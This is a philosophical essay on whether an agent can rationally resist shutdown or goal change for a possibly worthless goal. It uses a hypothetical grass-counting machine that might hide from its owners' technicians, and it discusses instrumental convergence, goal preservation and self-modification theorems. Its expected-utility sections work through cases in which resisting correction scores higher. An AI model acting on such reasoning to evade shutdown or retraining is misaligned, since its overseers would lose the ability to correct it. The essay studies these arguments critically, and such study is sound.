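# Can it be rational to preserve yourself for the sake of goals that may not be worth keeping?

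## The question and the terms it uses

An agent with a goal usually has a reason to keep existing and a reason to keep the goal, since both make success more likely. Decision theorists and philosophers of practical reason (the study of what agents have reason to do) use "self-preservation" for acting so that one continues to exist and operate, and "goal preservation" for acting so that one's later self has the same final goals. Both make sense when the goal is good. A doctor who wants to cure a disease, for example, has good reason to stay healthy and to stay interested in curing it. It is harder to say whether they are rational when the goal is pointless or harmful, or when the agent itself has come to doubt it.

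Suppose a capable machine, the counter, has only one final goal, which is to count blades of grass. It is halfway through counting a large lawn when it learns that tomorrow its owners will either shut it down or give it a different goal. It could hide or lock the technicians out. Would that be rational?

The counter is based on an example from the political philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) imagined a man whose only pleasure is to count the grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. The man is otherwise intelligent and supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems for a fee. Rawls defined a person's good as the successful execution of a rational plan of life, so he accepted that this man's good is counting grass. He did so only after trying other explanations, such as the possibility that the man is neurotic and counts grass to avoid people, and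 only on the assumption that there is no feasible way to alter the man's condition. The counter's case drops that assumption, because the owners intend to alter the counter's condition. It also raises a different question. Rawls asked what was good for the man, which leaves open whether the man should fight to keep his taste for counting grass.

It matters that the counter has only one goal. As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues, self-preservation can serve one of an agent's goals without serving the whole set. If the counter also wanted its owners to get what they want, and wanted this more, it might do best by not resisting the technicians.

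### Goals, means and two senses of "rational"

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues only because it helps with a final goal. The philosopher Chris Heathwood draws the same distinction between desires in *The Problem of Defective Desires* (2005), using the example of someone who wants to turn on the CD player only to hear the Pixies. For the counter, charging its battery and staying in existence are both instrumental goals. Most people also value staying alive for its own sake, but an artificial agent need not. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes agents that place no final value on their own survival but would still care about it as a means. The counter is such an agent, so if it resists, it does so for the sake of counting grass.

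Instrumental rationality is taking suitable means to one's goals, whatever they are. Ends-rationality is choosing and revising final goals in light of the reasons for and against them. A smoker who decides to quit but keeps buying cigarettes fails at instrumental rationality. Whether quitting was a goal worth adopting is a question of ends-rationality. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Rhyss's summary of a paper written with Helena Ward and Jen Semler, uses slightly different names for this pair and calls instrumental rationality "means-rationality".

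Having a goal, in this sense, takes more than wanting something. Jonathan Way's encyclopedia entry *Instrumental Rationality* points out that a person may want both to finish a paper tonight and to see the last showing of a film. That person will fail to take the means to one of the two, and this isn't irrational. Someone who intends to finish the paper but does nothing about it is less rational. In the discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Rhyss similarly defined a goal as an end that an agent intends to bring about. The counter has a goal in this sense because it intends to count the lawn.

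The word "rational" has two senses when applied to intentions. One is structural rationality, which is coherence among an agent's attitudes, whether or not there are good reasons for them. An agent falls short of it when it intends an end, believes that it will achieve the end only if it intends certain means, and does not intend those means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of a person who intends to go to medical school, believes that this requires taking the entrance exam, and does not intend to take it. An observer can identify this fault without knowing the person's grades or whether medicine would suit them.

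Suppose the counter intends to finish the lawn, believes that it will finish only if it intends to hide from the technicians, and does not intend to hide. These attitudes are incoherent whether or not counting grass is worthwhile. Defenders of a narrow-scope requirement hold that, given its goal, the counter must resolve the conflict by intending to hide, while defenders of a wide-scope requirement let it drop the goal instead. The conflict depends on the counter's belief that there is no other way to finish. If it expects its owners to install a replacement that will finish the lawn, it can coherently intend that the lawn be counted and accept shutdown.

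Substantive rationality is responding correctly to the reasons there are, including reasons for and against goals. Someone who bets their life savings on a horse fails at this, even if their attitudes are consistent with one another, because there are strong reasons against the bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a madman whose strongest desire is to set off a nuclear war and who knows that pressing a certain button will do it. If he intends to press the button, he is coherent. Whether he ought to press it depends on where reasons come from. On a desire-based theory, he ought to, because an agent ought to do whatever would best satisfy its strongest present intrinsic desires. On a value-based theory, he presumably ought not to, because the ends worth achieving depend on what has value independently of anyone's desires.

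Ends-rationality is the part of substantive rationality that concerns final goals. Substantive rationality also covers beliefs, so believing in astrology against the evidence is another failure of it. Some philosophers, including T. M. Scanlon and John Broome, use the word "rational" only for coherence. They would agree that the madman ignores reasons against starting a nuclear war, but they would not call him irrational for it. Some disagreement about the counter is therefore about the meaning of "rational", and it helps to check which of the two senses a verdict uses.

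### What the counter stands to gain

Talk of necessary means is all-or-nothing, and the counter's choice involves chances: it might hide and still get caught. The standard tool for such choices is expected utility theory, the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), which surveys its rivals. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

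$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Here $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent performs act $A$, and $U(o)$ is the numerical utility of that outcome. Under the theory, the agent should choose the act with the highest total.

Give the counter two possible outcomes. Either something counts the whole lawn, which has a utility of 100 for the counter, or nothing does, which has a utility of 0. Suppose that resisting gives a 70 per cent chance of a full count and that accepting the owners' plans gives 10 per cent, since some later machine might take up the job. Then:

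$$EU(\text{resist}) = 0.7 \times 100 + 0.3 \times 0 = 70$$

$$EU(\text{accept}) = 0.1 \times 100 + 0.9 \times 0 = 10$$

The counter should resist. The numbers are invented, but the structure is general, and it shows more clearly if one subtracts the second line from the first:

$$EU(\text{resist}) - EU(\text{accept}) = (0.7 - 0.1) \times (100 - 0) = 60$$

The first bracket measures how much resisting helps the goal, and the second measures how much better a counted lawn is than an uncounted one. The familiar argument for self-preservation concerns only the first bracket and takes the second as given.

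How safe that is depends on what utility measures. Contemporary decision theorists usually treat it as a measure of the agent's own preferences, which makes the second bracket positive simply because the counter prefers counted lawns. Broome treats it as a measure of objective betterness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's companion entry on expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, describes both readings. On Broome's reading, if a counted lawn is no better than an uncounted one, the second bracket is zero. Resisting and accepting are then equally good, and any drawback to resisting makes accepting better. If counting does harm, the bracket is negative, and the more resisting raises the odds of success, the worse it is.

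The formula also requires a single utility function. When the owners propose to change the counter's goal, the change could be evaluated with either the function it has now or the one it would have afterwards, and the formula doesn't determine which to use.

### Surviving and keeping the goal

Shutdown and a change of goal threaten different things. An agent can survive without its goal, and the goal can outlast the agent.

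| | Something still pursues the goal | Nothing pursues the goal |
|---|---|---|
| **The counter survives** | It goes on counting grass | It keeps running, but now it waters flowers |
| **The counter ends** | The owners scrap it, and a copy or successor goes on counting | The owners scrap it and abandon the count |

Bostrom therefore lists self-preservation and goal preservation (which he calls goal-content integrity) as separate instrumental values. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had drawn a similar distinction in *The basic AI drives* (2008), which treats protecting one's utility function and protecting oneself as separate drives.

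How the counter should judge the lower left cell depends on whether it wants the grass counted or wants to do the counting itself. If it doesn't mind who counts, a successor on the lawn is nearly as good as the counter itself, and much better than a future in which the counter survives and waters flowers. It then has an interest in surviving only as long as it would still be counting. If it wants to do the counting itself, the successor doesn't help. Strictly speaking, the successor case is also not one of goal preservation, because there is no later self to have the goal. The counter is instead protecting the prospect that the lawn will be counted, which another agent fulfills.

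### Four kinds of doubtful worth

A goal's worth can be doubtful in four ways that are easy to confuse. The goal may be worthless, it may be harmful, the agent may be uncertain of its worth, or the agent may wish on reflection that it did not have the goal.

Counting grass is the stock example of a worthless goal. Heathwood lists it under "pointless desires", which, along with ill-informed, irrational and base desires, are supposed counterexamples to the theory that a life goes well to the extent that it satisfies the person's desires. He defends the theory, and Rawls too was willing to say that counting grass was good for the man in his example. "Worthless" therefore has to mean that there is no reason to achieve the goal except that the agent has it, which is narrower than saying that pursuing it is bad for the agent. (A strict desire-based theorist may reply that there is never any other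 reason to achieve a goal.) Worthless goals may need their own answer because pursuing one need not hurt anybody, so an objection to protecting it has to rest on the lack of reasons in favour or on the drawbacks of protecting it.

The madman's goal is harmful, so there are reasons against his succeeding. Those reasons also count against his survival, because the better he is at staying alive and at his post, the more likely the war is.

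If an agent that counts grass thinks there is an even chance that counting matters, it may have a reason to survive so that it can find out. This is separate from its goal of counting grass, and could be a reason to survive without being a reason to keep that goal unchanged.

The agent that rejects its own goal on reflection resembles a man in Way's entry who decides, against his better judgment, to pursue an affair with his neighbour's wife. Way observes that the man still seems to be under some rational pressure to take the means to that end. This case may need separate treatment because the agent itself objects to the goal, so a critic can find fault without appealing to any outside standard of value.

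These four can overlap, but one can also be present without the others. Worthlessness and harm are features of the goal, and an agent may fail to see either, as the madman presumably does. Doubt and rejection are the agent's attitudes toward the goal, and they may be mistaken. For example, a nurse at the end of a bad year might come to doubt the worth of nursing and be wrong.

### Four answers

One view is that it is rational for the counter to resist whenever resisting makes a full count more likely, because rationality concerns only the choice of means. A second view, which Rhyss, Ward and Semler defend for goal preservation, is that the counter may protect its goal but makes no instrumental mistake if it gives the goal up. A third is that a worthless goal gives the counter no reason to protect either the goal or itself. This fits a principle that Way finds in Christine Korsgaard and Joseph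 Raz, that we ought to take the means only to ends we ought to pursue. The last view is that the answer depends on what the counter itself thinks of counting grass, so resisting might be rational if it has no doubts and irrational if it suspects it is wasting its time.

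## The view that rationality judges only the means

If rationality judges only the means, an agent can make errors of reasoning in choosing how to pursue a final goal, but not in having that goal. Someone who holds this view can think that counting grass is a waste of electricity and still think it rational for the counter to resist its owners, because resisting is a promising way to finish counting the lawn. The classic source is *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) by the Scottish philosopher David Hume.

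### Hume on reason and passion

Hume argued that reason alone cannot move a person to act. Reasoning reveals how ideas relate and what causes what. A merchant adds up his accounts with a customer because he wants to know what he can pay his debts with, and if he wanted nothing, the total would not interest him. Hume inferred that reason alone also cannot oppose a passion, his term for desires as well as emotions. Only an opposing impulse could do that, and a faculty able to supply one could also start an action by itself.

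Hume's other argument is that a belief can be false because it represents the world as being a certain way, whereas a desire represents nothing. He compared being angry to being thirsty or more than five feet tall, since all three are conditions a person is in and none can contradict a truth.

Hume thought a passion could be unreasonable in only two ways. It may rest on a belief in something that does not exist, or lead the person to choose means that will not work. Even then, he added, the fault strictly lies in the judgment. Where there is no false judgment, it is not contrary to reason even to "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger".

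The counter's preference is mild by that standard. It could be criticized for fighting for a lawn that its owners had already paved over, or for hiding in the first shed the technicians would search, because each involves a false belief. But wanting the lawn counted doesn't involve a false belief, and neither does the madman's desire for a nuclear war. Hume also thought it was not contrary to reason for people to prefer what they acknowledge to be their own lesser good, so an agent is not unreasonable merely because it admits that it would be better off with another goal.

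Many goals that look final would not pass this test so easily. In Hume's example, a person wants a fruit because they expect it to taste excellent, and stops wanting it once convinced that it doesn't. If the counter counted grass only because it believed that its owners needed the figure, it would have no goal left to defend once it learned that they didn't. But counting would then have been an instrumental goal. The hard case is the agent that wants the grass counted for no further reason, and Hume's argument gives no grounds for calling that goal irrational.

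On this view, reason doesn't require anyone to value survival for its own sake. Hume listed the love of life among the calm instincts that people mistake for conclusions of reason because they feel so little agitation when they act on them. He also thought it consistent with reason to choose his own total ruin to spare a stranger slight uneasiness. A machine without the instinct therefore makes no mistake if it doesn't value its life.

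### From Hume to a requirement on means

Hume's own account does not support his followers' claim that it is irrational to fail to take the necessary means to one's ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on instrumental rationality repeats John Broome's example of a guest in a burning hotel who intends to live and knows that the only way out is through the window. The guest sits on the windowsill singing until the flames arrive. This is plainly irrational, but the guest has no false belief, so Hume's account gives no grounds for criticism. Some scholars conclude that Hume was a sceptic about practical reason altogether and that "Humean" is a misleading name for the view that rationality concerns means.

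The modern view therefore adds a requirement that Hume did not state. It holds that people are irrational if they keep an end but refuse the means they believe necessary to it. Its defenders then need to explain why this is the only requirement of rationality, when requirements of prudence or morality seem no stranger.

The same encyclopedia entry sets out an explanation by James Dreier (2001), which builds on Lewis Carroll's story of a tortoise that accepts the premises of a valid argument but will not draw the conclusion. Achilles adds another premise, that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The tortoise accepts that too and still draws no conclusion. Similarly, if someone has ends but never moves from an end to its means, giving them the additional end of being instrumentally rational would be useless, since they would not take the means to that end either. Dreier concluded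 that nobody can give reasons to a person who does not already reason from ends to means, and that the only ultimate reasons are instrumental ones.

The first conclusion is more secure than the second. The counter could not respond to any practical reason without being able to connect ends with means, but Dreier's argument doesn't establish that every reason the counter responds to must start from an end it already has. Someone who cannot follow an argument may still have good reason to believe its conclusion.

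### What decision theory asks of preferences

Decision theory gives the view a more exact form. The usual foundation for expected utility is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences among gambles, and it starts from four axioms:

- **Completeness.** For any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If it ranks $A$ at least as high as $B$, and $B$ at least as high as $C$, it ranks $A$ at least as high as $C$.
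- **Continuity.** If it prefers $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C$, some gamble between $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good to it as $B$.
- **Independence.** If it prefers $A$ to $B$, it also prefers a gamble with some chance of $A$ to the same gamble with $B$ in place of $A$.

An agent whose preferences satisfy all four ranks gambles as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function.

The letters in these axioms are placeholders. If a set of preferences satisfies the axioms, it will still satisfy them after two outcomes are swapped throughout, such as "the lawn gets counted" and "nobody counts the lawn", because each axiom concerns only the pattern of the ranking. A doctor who prefers cures to deaths and a poisoner who prefers deaths to cures can both satisfy the axioms. The economist Maurice Allais accepted this consequence. Apart from the condition of consistency, he wrote, "Ends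 are completely arbitrary." The philosopher Brian Kim, in *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, quotes the line as an example of the Humean view of rationality that many decision theorists share.

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a lecture transcript about the drives he expected in advanced AI, illustrates what the axioms do rule out. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, using up fuel and time without ending up anywhere they liked better. The problem is how the three preferences fit together, not the wish to be in Memphis.

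Omohundro went further and predicted that self-improving machines would remove such inconsistencies from themselves, because rivals could exploit them. Bostrom doubts that the incentive is so general. An agent that expects to meet no clever bookmakers, or that refuses to bet, loses little by being somewhat incoherent, and making its beliefs consistent takes effort. Whoever is right, the counter has a reason to hide as long as it prefers a counted lawn and thinks that hiding makes one more likely, even if it is incoherent about other things.

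Kim's objection is different and applies mainly to people. In an experiment he describes, students chose between a job paying $36,500 with 5 days of vacation and one paying $31,500 with 15. Most preferred the higher salary. Later they were asked what salary would make a job with 5 days exactly as good to them as the job with 15. Most named a figure above $36,500, which implies that they preferred the longer vacation. If people construct preferences on the spot like this, then consistency within a single decision can't be all there is to instrumental rationality, since some standard should also govern how preferences are constructed. This makes the theory hard to apply to human beings, who may have no settled ranking, but the counter has one by hypothesis.

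### The argument for staying in existence

Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", by which he meant tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. His main example was a robot built to play chess. Its argument for surviving has few steps:

1. The robot chooses whichever action it expects to serve its goal best.
2. Its goal is to play good chess, now and in the future.
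3. If somebody switches it off, it will play no more chess.
4. So, other things equal, it will try to stop anybody from switching it off.

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, compressed this argument into a single conditional and reported that his nine-year-old nephew could explain it to friends. Adults in his audiences had been less receptive. The argument's simplicity is part of its strength. It doesn't assume that the robot fears death or is attached to itself, or that chess is worth playing. Each step would work equally well if the robot's goal were to count grass instead of to play good chess.

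Bostrom makes a weaker claim. He argues that if an agent's final goal extends into the future, then in many scenarios the agent will be able to make success more likely if it still exists. This gives it an instrumental reason to keep existing. He claims only that this reason will arise under a fairly wide range of conditions, and other reasons may outweigh it.

The hedges matter because the argument does not apply to every agent. A machine whose only goal is to count ten blades by noon has no reason to preserve itself after noon. A machine that expects an equally good replacement gains little by resisting its own removal. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) considers a system with many copies and argues that losing one would be less catastrophic, but that each copy would usually still want to preserve itself because it would be more certain of its own commitment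 to the goal than of the others'. In all these cases, the strength of the agent's reason to survive depends on how much its survival improves the chances of achieving its goal.

### The argument for keeping the goal

Goal preservation needs a separate argument, since a change of goal leaves the agent running. Bostrom's can be laid out like this:

1. An agent will probably do more for its present final goal in the future if it still has that goal then.
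2. The agent now ranks its options by how well they serve its present final goal.
3. So it now has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to that goal.

The argument covers only final goals. An intelligent agent will often drop instrumental goals as it learns more. The counter, for example, would drop its planned route across the lawn if it found a better one.

Bostrom states the first premise outright. The second is easier to miss because it is only implied by the phrase "present final goals". It is even less obvious in Omohundro's talk, where he remarked that the best way to maximise your utility is to maximise your utility and not some other one. This is a truism if "your utility" means the function you have when you choose, but it doesn't favour keeping that function if it means whatever function you have when the results come in. Philosophers disagree over what, if anything, justifies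 the first reading.

In the best-known illustration, from *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) imagine offering Gandhi a pill that he knows will make him want to kill people. He will probably refuse it. According to *Preference stability*, he reasons that the pill would make him want to murder people, so he would murder some and more people would die, which he regards as bad. He judges the pill by his current values, so the satisfaction that a later, murderous Gandhi would get from killing gives him no reason to take it.

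The same text then gives the example of a machine that always does what it expects will produce the most paperclips. If it stopped wanting paperclips, it would make fewer of them, so it will not choose to stop wanting them. Both versions assume that the agent can foresee the results. A less capable machine might not know which changes to its code would alter its goal, and could lose the goal by accident.

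The argument works as well in the paperclip case as in Gandhi's, but the paperclip case has less intuitive appeal, so we should be careful about what the pill example establishes. Nearly everybody thinks Gandhi is right to refuse the pill, but they may think so because his goal is good rather than because his reasoning is sound. We can separate these explanations by imagining a contract killer who uses the same reasoning to refuse a pill that would make him gentle. A reader who admires Gandhi's refusal but finds the killer's perverse is responding, at least partly, to the content of their goals. Someone who holds that rationality judges only means has to say that the two refusals are equally rational and that the difference between them is moral.

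Omohundro and Bostrom both allow exceptions. An agent might delete part of its utility function if that part took up a lot of storage and the agent never expected to use it. It might openly adopt a taste for revenge to deter attacks. It might also have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion. Bostrom adds that other people's preferences about an agent's goals can give the agent a reason to change those goals. The counter, for instance, might acquire a genuine commitment to keeping promises if that were the only way to get its owners to let it finish the lawn.

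These exceptions are consistent with the reasoning, because in each one the agent's existing goals favor the change. Human behavior is harder to explain this way. Bostrom mentions people who decide to have a child, expecting to love the child for its own sake, although they do not yet care much for children. He suggests that they may already value becoming someone who loves in that way, or value the experience of being a parent. That may be true, but if any willing change of goals can count as serving some earlier goal, the claim that agents protect their goals loses much of its content.

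Apart from the exceptions, the tendency does not seem to depend on having a special goal. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow finds a bias towards preserving desires even among agents whose desires are randomly selected.

### Three kinds of agent that can rewrite their goals

Whether an agent protects its goal depends on how it scores the future, and Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, made this precise. In their model an agent acts in a series of steps. At each step $t$ it chooses a pair,

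$$a_t = (\check{a}_t,\, u_{t+1}),$$

where $\check{a}_t$ is an ordinary action in the world and $u_{t+1}$ is the utility function it will have at the next step. Keeping its goal means choosing $u_{t+1} = u_t$. The world then responds with an observation. Each utility function gives every history of actions and observations a score between 0 and 1, and it ignores the record of rewrites, so the agent receives no penalty for changing its goal as such. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later scores count for less.

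Everitt and colleagues compared three ways to value a plan. With $h_k$ for the history up to step $k$, they are:

$$\text{Hedonistic:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{k+1}(h_k)\Big]$$

$$\text{Ignorant:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{t}(h_k)\Big]$$

$$\text{Realistic:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\text{re}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{t}(h_k)\Big]$$

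The formulas differ in the subscripts on $u$ and on the expectation. The subscript on $u$ shows which function the agent uses to score each step. The hedonistic agent uses the function it will have by then, while the other two agents use the one they have now. The subscript "ig" on the expectation means that the agent predicts its future as if changing its goal would not change how it chooses actions, while "re" means that it predicts it would act on the changed goal.

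| Agent | Function that scores the future | Attitude to changing its goal | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have at each later step | Seeks a change | Gives itself a trivial goal |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | Indifferent | Damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | The one it has now | Avoids harmful changes | Resists correction |

Theorem 14 concerns the hedonistic agent. Let $u'$ be a utility function that gives every possible history a score of 1. A policy of adopting $u'$ at every step is then optimal, since it earns a total of

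$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma},$$

and no policy can earn more when 1 is the highest score available. What the agent does in the world makes no difference to the total. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a chess program that types its moves into a text interface and finds a bug that lets it rewrite its own utility function. It sets the function to return 1 whatever happens, and it has no further reason to play well. A similar result holds if the hedonistic agent correctly predicts how it will behave after the change, so the fault does not lie in its forecasting.

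Such an agent might not even be easy to switch off. In the worst scenario that Everitt and colleagues describe, it cares only about surviving so that it can keep getting perfect scores. In a milder scenario, it doesn't care whether it survives. They leave open which conditions lead to each scenario.

The ignorant agent values the future by its present utility function but doesn't see that a new goal would change its behaviour. Theorem 15 shows that the agent assigns the same value to a plan whichever rewrite the plan includes. It might therefore rewrite itself into something useless without expecting any loss. Valuing the future by the present goal doesn't protect that goal unless the agent also understands the effects of losing it.

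Theorem 16 is the formal counterpart of the argument for goal preservation. Suppose that an agent starts with a policy $\pi_1$ that is optimal by the realistic formula with its first utility function, $u_1$. Write $\pi_t$ for whatever policy it has turned itself into by step $t$. The theorem states that, at every step the agent actually reaches,

$$Q^{\text{re}}_1\big(h\,\pi_t(h)\big) = Q^{\text{re}}_1\big(h\,\pi_1(h)\big),$$

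where $h$ is the history so far and $Q^{\text{re}}_1$ is the value of an action as $u_1$ scores it. In words, the action that the altered agent picks is exactly as good, by the original goal, as the one the original agent would have picked.

The proof works forward one step at a time. Suppose the agent has chosen optimally by $u_1$ so far and is considering a successor that would act suboptimally after some observation. Because the agent gives every observation a positive probability, this mistake lowers the expected value of choosing the successor, and keeping $\pi_1$ would be better. An agent that chooses optimally will therefore not pick that successor, and the same reasoning applies at the next step.

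Bill Hibbard had shown earlier that some optimal policy does not self-modify, but his result left open the possibility that other optimal policies are harmful. Theorem 16 covers all optimal policies. It permits changes that make things no worse as measured by $u_1$, including useful ones such as a rewrite that makes the agent compute faster. The chess program would not change its utility function, because it would foresee that a version of itself with perfect scores would win fewer games.

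The guarantee doesn't cover an agent that tampers with the chessboard program to receive the reward for winning without winning, because that changes the agent's observations, not its goal. The model also assumes that the agent knows which of its actions would modify it, and it leaves out other people who might modify the agent. The theorem applies to the counter only if the owners' proposal is treated as something the counter can accept or block. The counter is then choosing its next utility function, and it will block the change if it reasons realistically.

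### Ten days on the lawn

A simpler notation brings out the choice of scoring rule. Let $s_t$ be what happens on day $t$, and let $t_0$ be today, the day of the decision. Write $V_{t_0}$ for the agent's goal today and $V_t$ for the goal it has on day $t$. The agent can add up the coming days in either of two ways:

$$\sum_t V_{t_0}(s_t) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_t V_t(s_t)$$

The realistic agent uses $V_{t_0}$, scoring every day by the goal it has today, while the hedonistic agent uses $V_t$, scoring each day by the goal it has on that day.

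Suppose the counter has ten days left, including today, and counts 1,000 blades of grass a day. If it blocks the owners from changing its goal, it counts grass on all ten days. If it accepts their new goal after the first day, it spends the other nine days watering flowers and achieves 5,000 units of the new goal on each of them.

| | Keep counting | Accept the new goal after day one |
|---|---|---|
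| Score by $V_{t_0}$ | 10 × 1,000 = **10,000** | 1,000 + 9 × 0 = **1,000** |
| Score by $V_t$ | 10 × 1,000 = **10,000** | 1,000 + 9 × 5,000 = **46,000** |

The counter should keep its goal under $V_{t_0}$, which scores keeping it at 10,000 and giving it up at 1,000. It should give the goal up under $V_t$, which scores giving it up at 46,000 and keeping it at 10,000. The facts are the same in both rows, and the counter predicts and calculates correctly in both. Discounting the later days would shrink the totals without changing either ranking.

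The $V_t$ total, however, adds blades of grass to units of flower-watering. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number does not change how it ranks gambles, so the 5,000 units a day could just as well have been 500. The total for accepting would then be 1,000 + 9 × 500 = 5,500, and $V_t$ would rank keeping the old goal higher. The rule therefore gives no definite answer until somebody fixes a common scale for the two goals. $V_{t_0}$ avoids the problem because it scores everything in blades.

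$V_t$ doesn't make the counter obedient either. If it could choose its own replacement goal, it would have no reason to settle for flowers. Some other goal would give a higher score for less work, and the extreme case is the utility function from Theorem 14, which returns the top score whatever happens. The counter also might not accept shutdown, because an agent can be willing to lose its goal and still have a reason to keep existing. If a day on which it doesn't exist scores zero, then under both rules shutdown after day one is worth 1,000 and carrying on is worth 10,000.

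### The narrow sense of "rational"

On this view, calling the grass counter rational for resisting is consistent with thinking that its goal is silly, or that its owners are entitled to change the goal and should.

Not all the writers who supplied the arguments hold that this is the only kind of rationality. Bostrom uses "intelligence" for something like instrumental rationality, meaning skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. He discusses a character of Derek Parfit's who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, but is indifferent to any that will fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, and needs only the claim that such a person could be an excellent planner. He is predicting what capable machines would do, and he can be right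 even if they fall short of some fuller standard of reason. Anyone who quotes him to show that the counter is *fully* rational also needs Hume's premise that no fuller standard exists.

An agent's reason to protect its goal can also differ from everyone else's reason to want it protected. Yudkowsky and colleagues use the Gandhi pill to argue that most goals would be stable, but note that an AI with the explicit moral values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. They consider fixed moral values clearly undesirable, though they think most random changes would be worse.

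The theorem about realistic agents should be read with the same care, because it depends on how performance is measured. Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its first utility function, $u_1$, tacitly assuming that $u_1$ captures what the designers want. They call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well by this measure, since these agents are defined as maximising expected $u_1$. If they had measured performance by whatever utility function an agent has at each later time, the hedonistic agent would have performed best, and Theorem 14 would have proved it.

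So the theorem shows how an agent will behave if it scores the future by its current goal and foresees the effects of changing that goal, but it gives no reason why an agent ought to score the future that way. Designers who trust $u_1$ have a reason to build a realistic agent, because it will keep pursuing the goal they want. But the counter's owners, who now want their flowers watered, would have been better off with a different machine.

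## The view that rationality permits goal preservation but never requires it

If no theorem shows that an agent ought to judge its future by its current goal, an agent that gives up its goal may not be making a mistake. Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue for this view in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (*Philosophical Studies*, July 2025). Instrumental convergence is the thesis that certain instrumental goals, such as staying in existence, help with most final goals, so we can expect a very capable agent to pursue them even if we don't know its final goals. Southan, Ward and Semler argue that goal preservation isn't one of these instrumental goals.

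### The timing problem

Their argument concerns only instrumental rationality, and it can be laid out in four steps:

1. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it has.
2. If an agent abandons a goal, any resulting failure to achieve the goal comes after the agent has abandoned it.
3. By then the agent no longer has the goal.
4. So an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take a required means to a goal it has.

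If the grass counter gives up its goal tonight, half the lawn will go uncounted. But from tomorrow it will no longer have that goal, so it won't be neglecting any of its goals.

Southan accepts that keeping a goal is usually rational, because it normally makes success more likely. He denies only that dropping the goal is irrational. Southan, Ward and Semler therefore argue that the usefulness of keeping a goal doesn't show that a rational agent will tend to keep it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* cites their paper among the objections to instrumental convergence.

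They also don't predict that AI systems will rewrite their goals. The hedonistic agent that Everitt and colleagues described seeks a new goal because it expects a higher score. Southan's point doesn't depend on any such gain, because it requires only that abandoning a goal doesn't frustrate anything.

The authors deliberately leave ends-rationality out of the argument. An agent that revises its final goals in light of reasons could obviously drop one. But defenders of instrumental convergence usually hold the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so they can't assume that a superintelligence will choose its goals well.

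Giving up a goal can still be a mistake of another kind. Southan imagines that the last human on Earth has the goal of holding consistent values, then gives it up and becomes inconsistent. If consistency was good for this person, they have made a mistake about their own good, though not an instrumental one. A machine without well-being could not make that mistake. Similarly, if Gandhi believes that murder is wrong, he may have a reason to refuse the murder pill so that he doesn't become a murderer, but we can't take moral facts for granted in a thesis about all rational agents.

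### Ronya's cake

In one of the paper's cases, Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever somebody offers her some. On Monday night she deliberates about whether to keep this goal and decides to abandon it. On Tuesday a friend offers her cake and she declines. She never refuses cake while she has the goal, because there is none to refuse on Monday and she has abandoned the goal by Tuesday.

A reader objected that Ronya should have calculated the consequences on Monday. If her goal is to refuse as few cakes as possible, she can foresee that keeping it will lead to no refusals and abandoning it will lead to at least one. Southan replied that she fails at her own goal zero times either way, because she no longer has the goal when she refuses a cake on Tuesday.

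Southan granted that cake is not the best case. One difficulty is that people usually want cake tomorrow only if they still feel like eating it then. If Ronya's goal includes that condition, losing her appetite doesn't frustrate it, and nobody would think her irrational. The counter, by contrast, wants the lawn counted whatever it may want later.

Much depends on whether we count failures or successes. Suppose again that the counter has ten days left and counts 1,000 blades a day, and that we ignore any day when it no longer has the goal.

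| | Keep the goal | Drop it after day one |
|---|---|---|
| Days on which it has the goal and fails to count | 0 | 0 |
| Blades it counts while it has the goal | 10,000 | 1,000 |

If the counter only has to avoid failures, the two options tie and it may choose either. If it has to count as many blades as it can, it should keep the goal, even though the nine days without counting are not held against it. The timing argument therefore depends both on the claim that failures don't matter once the goal has gone and on treating a goal as a standard that the agent must not fall short of, rather than as a quantity to maximise. That is a natural way to think about intentions, and Southan defines a goal as an end that an agent intends to bring about, but it is less natural for utility functions.

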